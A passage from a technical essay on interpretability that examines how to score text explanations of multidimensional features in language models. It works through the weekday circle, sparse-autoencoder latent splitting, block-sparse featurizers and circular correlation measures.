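where κ is the standard deviation of the activations at the "yes" tokens divided by their mean. Here κ² is 1.46. If only 1% of the tokens are weekdays, "days of the week" scores 0.64, and if 90% are weekdays it scores 0.25. Adding irrelevant text makes the explanation look better, because most of its score comes from separating weekdays from everything else.

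### The limit on a single number

These results follow from a general limit on how well one number can correlate with several independent directions. A feature with *d* dimensions has *d* axes whose readings are uncorrelated, which principal component analysis can find. Let *z*₁, … , *z*_d be these readings and *s* the simulator's prediction, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between *s* and the reading on axis *j* is then *r*ⱼ = E[*s z*ⱼ], where E is the average over tokens.

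Now subtract from *s* the part that the readings can account for, and take the average square of what is left:

E[(*s* − Σ *r*ⱼ*z*ⱼ)²] = 1 − 2 Σ *r*ⱼ² + Σ *r*ⱼ² = 1 − Σ *r*ⱼ².

The last sum has no cross terms because the axes are uncorrelated. An average of squares can't be negative, so Σ *r*ⱼ² is at most 1. With *d* axes, the squared correlations average at most 1/*d*, which is one half on a circle. If a simulator scores 1 on one axis, it must score 0 on all the others.

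Measuring the error on the whole vector, instead of averaging over axes, leads to a similar limit. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the real vectors. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Suppose we predict every coordinate as a multiple of *s* plus a constant, choosing the best multiples and constants. This linear readout explains a share *r*ⱼ² of the variance on axis *j*. Writing λⱼ for that variance, we get

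FVE = Σ λⱼ*r*ⱼ² / Σ λⱼ ≤ λₘₐₓ / Σ λⱼ.

The inequality holds because the *r*ⱼ² add up to at most 1, so the variances weighted by them add up to at most the largest variance. The FVE of a linear readout therefore cannot exceed the largest component's share of the total variance. If all *d* components have equal variance, that share is 1/*d*.

For the perfect weekday circle, on weekday tokens alone, different predictions give these results:

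| What the simulator outputs | *r*, cosine axis | *r*, sine axis | FVE of linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every day | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Day number, from Monday | −0.35 | −0.73 | 0.33 |
| Day number, from Sunday | −0.79 | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Closeness to Monday (the cosine) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The FVE no longer depends on where the numbering starts, which is an improvement. But the simulator that identifies every day gets only 0.33. The simulator that outputs closeness to Monday reaches the cap of 0.50, even though it gives the same output for days that share a cosine, such as Tuesday and Sunday.

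The cap is lower for features with more dimensions. For points spread evenly over a sphere, the three coordinates have equal variance, so a linear readout from a single number could explain at most a third of the total variance. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a spherical map of the night sky in seven open models. They gave each model prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to each object's position on a sphere and tested it on held-out objects. In all but one model, the fit explained up to 65–85% of the variance in the sky positions, with typical errors as low as 12° to 21°.

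A closed loop can also have a cap below one half if it bends through more than two dimensions. In the InceptionV1 block for curve orientation, Fel and colleagues split the loop into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn. These contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each wave occupies a plane, so if the variance is split evenly between the plane's two axes, the largest component has only about 30%. In DINOv3, where blocks used about three dimensions on average, a block with a stable rank of 3 has a cap of at most one third. (Stable rank is a measure of how many dimensions a set of values effectively fills.)

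### What the limit doesn't show

One number is enough to identify the day exactly. Putting the day number *k* into the formula (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)) gives the correct point on the circle every time, for an FVE of 1. Engels and colleagues used this formula in their interventions to move a model's activation to the point for a different day, given only that day's label.

The standard score fails here because it compares one number with a direction and allows only for a linear relationship between them. Changing the scale or offset of the predictions doesn't affect the correlation, but, as Chen notes, other increasing transformations generally do. Converting day numbers to a coordinate on the circle requires a transformation that both rises and falls, which is even further from linear. Scores that compare predicted angles or points directly don't have this limitation.

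If the researcher converts numbers to points by fitting a separate point for each of the seven labels, any set of labels works equally well. A simulator could then score perfectly by telling the days apart, even if it numbered them in a scrambled order, and the circular part of the explanation would add nothing to the score. The explanation gets credit for the circle only if the researcher fixes the circular arrangement before using the real points.

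### The same calculation for an open curve

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a curve with two ends, which makes the single-number problem milder because one direction follows the count closely. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe has an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99 between the count and the reading along the probe's direction. Length is still of little use, because they note that bending the curve keeps the vectors for different counts at similar lengths.

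If a researcher scored explanations against that reading, "the number of characters since the last line break" could score almost perfectly. Adding "arranged along a twisting curve" would not raise the score, because a straight line would produce the same readings. The standard score therefore doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the shape of the open curve right.

The linear probe also differs from a simulator in that it predicts the count from the whole vector, whereas a simulator predicts the vector from the count. In the proof above, the R² for predicting a number from all the readings is Σ *r*ⱼ², which is 0.66 for the day number on the perfect circle and close to its maximum of 1 for a near-perfect probe. The FVE for predicting the vector from the count can still be low if the direction that follows the count contains only a small part of the curve's variance.

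The published results for Haiku don't settle how low. Six components contain 95% of the variance, so the largest must have at least 16%, but it could have much more. The theory of Karkada and colleagues gives a rough guide for sequences with two ends, such as historical years. They place the sequence on a scale from −1 to 1 and assume that the association between two words falls off exponentially with distance. The variance of component *n* is then

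2σ / (1 + σ²*k*ₙ²),

where σ sets how slowly the association falls off and *k*ₙ is the frequency of the component's wave along the sequence. When σ is very large, the frequencies approach *n*π/2 and the variances follow the pattern 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The largest component's share is then 6/π², or 61%. Working through the same limit, a linear readout from the position itself has an FVE of 0.60, almost exactly at the cap. With σ = 1 the cap falls to 45%.

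So on this idealised open curve, the position number scores close to the maximum for a linear readout, whereas on the weekday circle it scores 0.33 out of a possible 0.50. The rest of the curve's variance is in its bends, which no linear readout of the position can recover. Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on years, not character counts, so Haiku's curve may have different proportions.

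### From Sunday back to Monday

A closed loop causes one more problem, even if the researcher avoids axes. Suppose we convert each real vector into its day number and correlate those numbers with the simulator's. The simulator now scores 1 if it gets every day right, but the penalty for a mistake depends on where in the week it falls.

If the simulator's only error is to label Thursday as Friday, the correlation over the seven days is 0.99. If its only error is to label Sunday as Monday, the correlation is 0.40. Both errors are off by one day, or 51.4° on the circle, but the second lowers the correlation far more because the numbering places Sunday and Monday six apart.

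A simulator that always predicts the following day scores only 0.25, because it predicts 0 (Monday) for Sunday, whose value is 6. If the days were a sequence with two ends, the same error would add 1 to every prediction and leave the correlation unchanged.

Starting the week on Sunday only moves the jump to between Saturday and Sunday. If the numbers rise by one each day, they have to drop by six somewhere to get back to the start. A finer numbering, such as an angle in degrees, has the same problem because it has to jump from 360° to 0°.

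Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested for this kind of jump in their models' maps of the sky. On a flat map, neighbouring objects on either side of the edge have very different longitudes. The test compared distances between objects in activation space with distances along each coordinate of a flat map and of a sphere. Among the strongest components, the sphere explained the distances well, while the flat map's longitude contributed nothing or had a negative weight. Scoring an explanation by its predicted longitude would therefore penalise small errors across an edge that exists only in the numbering.

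## When a circle is split across many one-number latents

Squeezing the weekday circle into one number fails, but a large sparse autoencoder spreads the circle over several latents, each with its own activation. A researcher can explain and score each latent separately, treat a group of latents as one unit, or train a featurizer whose units are blocks. The researcher has to choose among these options before choosing a scoring formula, because the choice determines what the explanation is supposed to explain.

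### The case for single latents

Simulation scoring can use a latent's activation directly because it is a single number. Suppose a latent is active only on "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" lets a simulator predict its activations almost perfectly, and nobody has to choose an axis or a starting day. The limit on how well one number can match several directions doesn't apply either, because the simulator predicts each of the seven day latents separately.

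Seven latents like this also keep the most important information, because the active latent identifies the day and its activation gives the strength. Their labels would not cover anything the model represents between the days, and the evidence that it represents anything there is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral 7B's point towards the neighbouring day, while Gupta and colleagues, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, found only small shifts of this kind.

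The best published support comes from the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents, including one active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths locate the count between them. Together, the ten latents closely reconstruct the average vectors for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe the latents and the curve as two interpretations of the same representation, in which the position can be read either from which latents are active and how strongly, or as a place along the curve.

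The latents were also more useful at the start of the project. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They add that describing a curve directly takes a lot of researcher time, and is straightforward only when the researcher already knows which continuous variable to look for. But they also see a drawback to latents, which they call a "complexity tax". Latents break the model into many small pieces and interactions, where a curve would give a simpler description.

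### How latents cover a curve

The number of weekday latents depends on the size of the autoencoder. In one family of autoencoders for GPT-2, the smallest has 768 latents, and a single latent responds to every day of the week. The largest has 98,304 latents, and ten of them respond to weekdays. Seven of these respond to one day each, and the other three respond to all seven days. Calendar years split less neatly, and many latents respond to a range of years or to the start and end of decades.

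Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reproduced this kind of splitting by training autoencoders of different sizes on points from an artificial circle of radius one. The larger autoencoders covered the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. The training loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

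Extra latents help because each one slightly lowers the penalty for representing the same circle. Michaud and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Suppose *n* latents point in evenly spaced directions, and a point lies halfway between two neighbouring ones. Reconstructing it exactly from those two takes activations that add up to 1/cos(π/*n*), which is 1.41 for 4 latents, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24.

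Michaud and colleagues worry that splitting a curved feature across many latents could crowd out rarer features. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls as *n*^−β when *n* latents represent it. If β is smaller than α, adding latents to a common curve can reduce the loss more than learning a new feature. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

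They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Engels and colleagues found similar variation in the weekday feature, where the radius tracks intensity, so the toy circle may exaggerate the problem.

Bhalla and colleagues give names to the different ways that latents can represent a curve. In **capture**, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. Formally, an autoencoder captures a curve at precision ε if there is a group *S*, with no more latents than the curve's subspace has dimensions, such that

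‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*d*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point *x* on the curve,

where the sum runs over the latents in *S*. In **tiling**, different latents cover different stretches. Tiling has two forms. A curve is shattered if the stretches hardly overlap, as with seven one-day latents. In **dilution**, several latents are active at each point and the sets overlap heavily, but no small group covers the whole curve.

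To test which of these happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each curve, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute curves, because the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the curve's subspace.

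The individual latents can look strange as a result. On the curve for years, most of the autoencoders had latents for the last digit, which activate every ten years, alongside latents for the decade. Bhalla and colleagues also found that latents from different autoencoders matched poorly in direction, but that the autoencoders agreed closely when compared by their activations on inputs from one curve. The curve therefore varies less between autoencoders than the individual latents do, and a score for a single latent depends partly on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

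### Rearranging the days

Suppose seven latents each respond to one day, and each has a correct explanation. Every simulation score is 1, and so is their average:

average score = (1/7) Σ *r*(*f*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the list of real activations of latent *i* and *s*ᵢ the list of simulated ones. The latents' directions appear nowhere in this formula. If we move the days to different corners of the heptagon and leave each latent attached to its day, the directions change but the activations and the scores don't.

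Seven days can go round a circle in 360 orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Only one of these is the calendar order, but all 360 get an average score of 1. So does a model that has no circle and gives each day its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The average therefore can't be higher for an explanation that says the days are in cyclic order, or lower for one that gets the order wrong.

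The argument is weaker when latents overlap. Take the latent from the earlier example, with an activation of 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 elsewhere, in texts where half the tokens are weekdays. With a simulator that answers only yes or no, different explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| "Monday" | 0.73 |
| "Monday and the days next to it" | 0.97 |
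| "Monday, Wednesday and Saturday" | 0.28 |

Here the score rewards naming the right neighbours, and seven explanations that all do so would together imply the cyclic order. But the reward depends on how wide the latents are, which depends partly on the autoencoder's size. If a larger autoencoder splits the same circle into one-day latents, the reward disappears even though the language model is unchanged. The scores also don't measure the shape beyond these overlaps, such as whether the loop is flat or bent.

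Bhalla and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that looking at directions in isolation can suggest a meaning that isn't there. For example, a latent that covers Saturday and Sunday might get the explanation "the weekend", which could score well even if the latent just covers one of several equally wide stretches of the circle. Real labels show a milder version of the problem. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the company Goodfire, looks at the temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B and gives one latent at the cold end the label "Cold weather and its effects" and one at the other end a label about extreme heat. Goodfire comments that each label may be accurate locally but miss the overall structure.

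Single latents are thus a reasonable unit for explaining what each latent responds to. Explaining how the days are arranged requires a unit that contains all the days and a score that uses their positions.

### Testing whether a feature comes apart

Grouping latents only makes sense if they belong to one feature. Engels and colleagues offer two tests for this, one for each way a multidimensional feature might reduce to features with fewer dimensions. Both tests start by rotating and shifting the feature's coordinates and dividing them into two parts, *a* and *b*.

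The feature is separable if some rotation makes *a* and *b* statistically independent. Their suggested example is the latitude and longitude of places. Exact independence is rare in real data, so they measure how close the feature comes:

*S*(**f**) = min *I*(*a*; *b*).

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part tells us about the other. The minimum is over rotations. A value near 0 means the feature splits into independent parts.

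The feature is a mixture if it combines cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. To measure this, Engels and colleagues look for a direction **v** and an offset *c* that put as many points as possible close to zero:

*M*ε(**f**) = max P( |**v**·**f** + *c*| < ε √E[(**v**·**f** + *c*)²] ).

They set ε to 0.1. A high score means some reading is nearly always zero while the feature is active, which suggests the feature is several separate features.

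The seven days make a good test case because seven labels could belong to a circle or to seven unrelated features. On an ideal weekday circle, no narrow band can hold more than two of the seven days, so *M* is 2/7, or 0.29. For a continuous circle, *M* would be about 0.22. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, a reading along Monday's direction would be zero on the other six days, and *M* would be 6/7, or 0.86. The circle also does well on separability, because its two coordinates share 1.95 bits of information even in the most favourable rotation, whereas independent coordinates would share none. These figures assume perfect points, and scatter in real activations would change them.

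Engels and colleagues applied both tests to two-dimensional views of 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents and ranked the clusters by the product of *S* and 1 − *M*. The weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two measures differently kept weekdays and years near the top but moved the months to 105th, so the ranking is better for finding candidates than for deciding close cases.

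Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are also purely statistical and can't show that the model uses the feature. They checked this separately for Mistral 7B by intervening in the plane they had found from a weekday cluster. They measured how much the model preferred the original answer to the answer for the substituted day, so a more negative number means a more effective intervention. At layer 8, the plane from the latents gave −2.01, and a circle fitted directly to the activations gave −2.58. At layer 6, where neither had been fitted, the plane from the latents gave −2.32, but the directly fitted circle gave 0.03. This is good evidence that a group of latents can pick out something that no single member does.

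### Finding the group

The tests need a candidate group of latents, and the obvious way to find one is to look for latents with similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way. They argue that an autoencoder is unlikely to represent a circle with just two latents, because both would often have to be active at once, which training penalises. It should instead learn many latents in the same plane, and neighbouring ones will have similar directions.

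Bhalla and colleagues object that similarity of direction is unreliable. Latents that capture a curve can be nearly perpendicular, and latents that tile distant stretches may point in quite different directions. They propose grouping latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

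*p*(*s*) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Plain correlation is less suitable because it also picks up indirect links, such as two latents that both follow the topic of a text.

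The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. This matters for weekdays, because seven one-day latents are never active on the same token and a search for latents that fire together would miss them. The average sign of the couplings within a group, which Bhalla and colleagues call signed cohesion, then indicates how the latents represent the curve:

| Regime | Latents in the group | Couplings | Signed cohesion |
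|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | Mostly positive | Near +1 |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative | Near −1 |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed | In between |

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether latents belong together, using three latents each for weekdays, colours and temperature. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the three groups most cleanly, while similarity of direction and correlation of activations failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, and similarity of direction worked for Engels and colleagues in GPT-2, so this comparison doesn't rule it out.

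Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias in Llama 3.1 8B. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training a workaround, because diluted curves have mixed couplings that blur the groups. Most of the curves they studied were diluted.

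The couplings show which latents belong together but don't give their positions on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes of the weekday and colour curves better by projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's directions than by using the latents' activations as coordinates. A researcher who scores a group should therefore use its latents to find the subspace, and take the positions from the projected activations.

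### Learning blocks from the start

Block-sparse featurizers avoid the grouping step by learning directions in groups. Fel and colleagues' simplest versions compute the coordinates for every block, keep the *k* blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and set the rest to zero. Coordinates can be negative, unlike the activations of latents, so a block with two directions can cover a circle around the origin. Two latents can't, because non-negative combinations of two directions only reach the wedge between them.

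Fel and colleagues regard tiling as the predictable result of penalizing each active direction. A curve in three dimensions uses three directions every time it appears, so a tight limit on active directions favors approximating each stretch of the curve with one. Penalizing each active block instead removes that incentive.

They tested this on artificial data, where each vector is the sum of a few points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best matched the shape's presence and measured the share of variance in the shape's contribution that the block reconstructed (R²). The three versions of the featurizer averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, where the best achievable was 0.99. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53. Fel, Kowal and Byun add in their summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With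 Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that the sparse autoencoder could use its best group of latents, equal in size to a block, so it wasn't limited to one direction per shape.

Two other designs with multi-dimensional units scored lower on the same data, at 0.71 and 0.38. Changing them to follow the block principle raised their scores to 0.85 and 0.88, which suggests that the principle accounts for much of the gain.

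Real activations have no known shapes to compare with, and larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction can't determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues use description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector at a fixed accuracy:

*L*(*x*) = log₂ C(*G*, *k*) + *L*(*z*) + *L*(*r*) + *L*(*D*)/*N*.

The first term is the description length needed to specify which *k* of the *G* blocks are active, where C(*G*, *k*) is the number of possible choices. The other terms are the description lengths of the coordinates *z*, the remaining error *r*, and the learned directions *D*, with the length for *D* spread over *N* tokens.

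Blocks save most on the first term, the bits needed to name what is active. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096, each with three directions, takes about 81 bits. A sparse autoencoder with the same 12,288 directions and 24 active ones needs about 247 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to transmit, but they need more coordinates. For the vision model DINOv3, the total number of bits was lowest with about two to four directions per block in one version of the featurizer and one to three in another. Fel and colleagues caution that these minima are shallow, and they trust the general trend more than any one block size.

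Description length applies to the whole set of blocks, whereas stable rank applies to one block at a time. If λⱼ are the variances of a block's coordinates along their principal axes, the stable rank is

Σ λⱼ² / λₘₐₓ².

A straight line has a stable rank of 1 and an even circle has a stable rank of 2, so the DINOv3 average of about 3 suggests that many visual features need more than one number. However, Fel and colleagues say in their summary that block sparsity is unlikely to suit every kind of model.

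For language models, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops a similar design with a penalty that lets each block shrink to the number of dimensions its feature needs. It includes a proof that one block can represent a whole feature and that the best possible solutions recover the feature's subspace. The proof does not establish whether training reaches such a solution.

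### Blocks split features too

It often doesn't in the version that Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, studied. They built artificial data from 128 features, half of them straight and half curved, and compared one of Fel and colleagues' featurizers with an ordinary sparse autoencoder of the same size. They also tried grouping the autoencoder's latents after training. In one dataset the features occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The table gives the average R² for recovering a feature:

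| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped afterwards, first method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped afterwards, partial correlations | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did best again, and correlations between features didn't affect them. But 0.77 is well below the figures that Fel and colleagues reported on their own data, partly because some features split across blocks. These features almost always split across exactly two blocks, whose directions were nearly perpendicular.

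Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when it equalled the number of features. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. With eight active blocks for four active features, every feature split. Which features split also varied between training runs, and over ten runs each feature ended up in a single block at least once. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that two blocks begin to learn the same feature early in training and that each then learns the parts the other misses, though they say they don't fully understand it.

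Two perpendicular blocks divide the curve's dimensions between them, whereas in tiling each latent covers a stretch of the curve. If a weekday circle were split between two such blocks, each would hold one axis, and an explanation of either block would have the same limits as an explanation of a single cosine.

Jerpelea and Ananthram reduce the problem with a rule called Tournament Top-K. For each input, it takes the blocks in order of size and skips any block whose directions overlap too much with those of a block already accepted. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90. They don't report the same improvement for real vision models. In those models, they found that most features were split among several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

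The opposite mistake also occurs. Some blocks with three directions held up to three unrelated straight features. A researcher could plot such a block's coordinates and ask an explainer what the shape means, when there is no shape to explain. Engels and colleagues' separability test should catch this if the features are independent, so it is worth running on blocks as well as on groups of latents. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a more recent design for vision models, uses objects in the images to guide the learning of groups, and tests whether each group's responses share a specific meaning, such as baseball gloves. This helps establish what a group represents, but a group can pass even if its coordinates mean nothing.

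## Scoring a predicted angle or a predicted point on a curve

If a block or group of latents covers the whole weekday circle, a researcher can read off each day's actual position. The most direct way to score an explanation of the circle is then to have the simulator predict positions too. At each token, the simulator predicts how strongly the feature is present and, where it is present, its position as an angle, a set of coordinates or a place along a curve.

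As of December 2026, no published study seems to score text explanations this way. Recent simulators still predict one number at a time. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues prompted their simulator for a list of numbers between 0 and 10. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a trained simulator to predict how far the activation vector extends along a single direction, and searches for the explanation with the highest correlation. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* comes a little closer because it used language models to judge whole groups of directions. GPT reviewers, who did not know which method had produced each group, gave GGF's groups an average coherence of 93.4%, against 67.9% for an ordinary block-sparse featurizer with supervision. However, the reviewers rated the coherence of each group's meaning and did not predict positions.

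The parts of the procedure exist separately. Statisticians have formulas for comparing angles, and interpretability researchers have fitted circles, helices and spheres to activations using known labels instead of a simulator. The weekday scores below are calculated for an ideal circle with all seven days equally common, and nobody has measured them in a model.

### From the simulator's answer to a point

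The real values come from the feature's own coordinates. The length of the coordinate vector gives the presence and its direction gives the position, as with the blocks of Fel and colleagues. A researcher can score presence with the ordinary correlation and score position only on tokens where the feature is actually present. If the simulator gives no position at one of those tokens, the researcher should fill in the average position. Otherwise, skipping difficult tokens could raise the simulator's score.

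A single vector score over all tokens can give a high score to an explanation that predicts only whether the feature is present, and not a token's position on the curve. In a real model, the centre of the weekday circle may be some distance from the other tokens. If that distance equals the circle's radius and 1% of tokens are weekdays, the explanation "days of the week" accounts for about half of the total variance, even though it doesn't predict where any day lies on the circle.

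OpenAI's method of averaging the simulator's possible answers fails for angles just as it does for day numbers. *Circular Data Correlation*, from NCSS's statistics software manual, points out that the simple average of 1° and 359° is 180°. Averaging points on the circle avoids this problem. If the simulator splits its probability evenly between Sunday and Monday, the average point lies midway between the two days, at 0.90 of the radius from the centre. An even split between Monday and Thursday gives a point at only 0.22 of the radius. So a vector can be short because the simulator spreads its probability over different days, even if it assigns probability 1 to the token being a weekday. This is another reason to have the simulator predict the feature's presence separately.

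The simulator also has no way to know where Monday lies on the researcher's axes, or whether the days run clockwise. Both are arbitrary. The researcher therefore has to align the predictions with the real points before comparing them. Let *z*ₜ be the real point at token *t* and *p*ₜ the predicted one. On one set of texts, we look for the rotation or reflection *Q*, the scale *s* and the offset *c* that minimise

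Σ ‖*z*ₜ − (*sQp*ₜ + *c*)‖².

We then keep *Q*, *s* and *c* fixed and score the predictions on a second set of texts. Statisticians call this kind of fit Procrustes alignment. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) used it to place ideal circles and helices on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, because the plane in that work was also defined only up to rotation and reflection.

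### Formulas for angles, points and curves

If the simulator predicts an angle θ̂ₜ and the real angle is θₜ, the simplest score is the mean cosine of the error:

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ cos(θₜ − θ̂ₜ).

The mean cosine is 1 if every angle is right, 0 on average for random guesses, and −1 if every prediction is on the opposite side of the circle. An error from Sunday to Monday lowers the score as much as one from Thursday to Friday, so there is no jump at the end of the week. The score ignores the length of both vectors, which is useful when the length mostly reflects whether the feature is present. However, it doesn't correct for uneven data. If the texts mention only Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, equally often, a simulator that always answers "Monday" gets 0.75. The mean cosine works best when the positions are spread fairly evenly, and it should come with the score of the best constant guess.

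A circular correlation coefficient measures whether two sets of angles move together. Fisher and Lee (1983), in *A Correlation-Coefficient for Circular Data*, discussed one that compares every pair of tokens:

*r*꜀ᵢᵣ꜀ = Σ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) sin(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ) / √[Σ sin²(θᵢ − θⱼ) × Σ sin²(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ)],

where each sum runs over all pairs with *i* < *j*. Adding the same angle to every prediction changes none of the differences, so the score needs no rotation. Its sign shows the direction: it is 1 for the right circle and −1 for the right circle run backwards. Since the direction is arbitrary here, the researcher should take the absolute value.

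In 1988, Jammalamadaka and Sarma proposed the more familiar-looking version that common statistics packages use. According to R Documentation's *Correlation Coefficient for Angular Variables*, it is Pearson's correlation with each deviation from the mean replaced by the sine of the deviation from the mean direction. This is a poor choice for weekdays. If the seven days are equally common, their average point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. R Documentation's *Circular correlation coefficient* has a special setting for data like this. Without it, small imbalances in the sample determine both mean directions. Perfect predictions would still score 1, because both sets of angles would have the same mean direction. But when the angles are evenly spread, small errors can change the predictions' mean direction a lot. The score is then roughly cos δ, where δ is the difference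 between the two mean directions, so nearly perfect predictions could score anything from −1 to 1. Fisher and Lee's version avoids this problem because it uses no mean direction.

For predicted points, the natural score is the aligned R²:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖*z*ₜ − (*sQp*ₜ + *c*)‖² / Σ ‖*z*ₜ − *z̄*‖²,

with both sums over the scoring texts. This is the FVE of the aligned predictions. It works in any number of dimensions, so it covers spheres and bent curves as well as circles, and it penalises errors in length as well as direction. It doesn't depend on which day the simulator puts first, how large it draws the circle, or which way round it goes. By design, then, it can't test an explanation that makes a claim about any of these.

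An open curve has a simpler option. Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the model's estimate of the character count as the nearest point on the curve to the activation, after projecting the activation into the curve's six-dimensional subspace. Let *u*ₜ be the place of that point along the curve and *û*ₜ the simulator's prediction. The rank correlation is

ρ = corr(rank(*u*ₜ), rank(*û*ₜ)),

the Pearson correlation after replacing each value by its rank. This is suitable when the explanation gives the order of the values but not their spacing, as in "low at the start of a line and rising towards the end". It ignores the shape of the curve completely. It also ignores how large the errors are: a simulator that overestimates every count by 20 characters still scores 1. If the explanation specifies a character count, the researcher should report the typical error in characters as well.

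Correlations from texts with different ranges of counts are not comparable, because the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more when the range is narrow. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probes had a root mean squared error of about 5 characters, which they take as a sign of noise in the representation itself. If all of this error is noise, a simulator that knows the exact count could still reach an ordinary correlation of 0.99 on texts with counts from 1 to 150, but only about 0.77 on texts with counts from 40 to 60.

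The rank correlation can't distinguish "a helix" from "a line", and the aligned R² can do so only if the explanation is precise enough to produce coordinates. For example, the simulator can calculate coordinates from "one turn every *T* characters, with a steady rise", with a number in place of *T*, but not from "the counts lie on a twisting curve".

### The weekday example

Different explanations could lead the simulator to arrange the seven days differently. The first two score columns use no alignment, and Fisher and Lee's coefficient does not require any.

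| Arrangement of the days | Mean cosine | R², unaligned | R², aligned | Fisher and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar order, correct start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calendar order, two days off | −0.22 | −1.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Calendar order, backwards from Monday | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Monday and Tuesday swapped | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Ordered by twos | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every day at the same angle | 0 | −1 | 0 | undefined |

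The second row shows why alignment is necessary. On a circle of radius one, an error of δ puts the prediction at a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos δ from the real point. The variance of the real points is 1, so the unaligned R² is 2 cos δ − 1. An error of two days is 102.9°, which gives an R² of −1.45. The explanation has the days in exactly the right order and differs only in the starting day, but it scores far below the 0 a simulator would get by always predicting the centre. Rotating the predictions back by two days raises the score to 1.

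In the fifth row, the explanation orders the days Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Alignment rightly doesn't help. The seven angular errors are spread evenly around the circle, so any rotation that fixes one day makes others worse by as much, with or without a reflection. The best fit sets the scale to zero and predicts the centre for every day, which gives an R² of 0.

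The last row is the explanation "days of the week" with a simulator that adds no information of its own. The simulator places every weekday at the same point, so the explanation scores 0 for position, though its presence score can be perfect. The ordinary simulation score never distinguished this explanation from the one that describes the circle, but the position score separates them as much as possible.

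A real simulator, however, will also use information that isn't in the explanation, such as the order of the days of the week. If the answer has to be an angle, a good language model will probably place the days in calendar order whether or not the explanation mentions a circle. The explanation "days of the week" would then score 1 after alignment, but the score would reflect the simulator's general knowledge and the hint in the answer format. This seems to me the most serious practical problem with the procedure, and detecting it requires control explanations.

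### How much the alignment may fit

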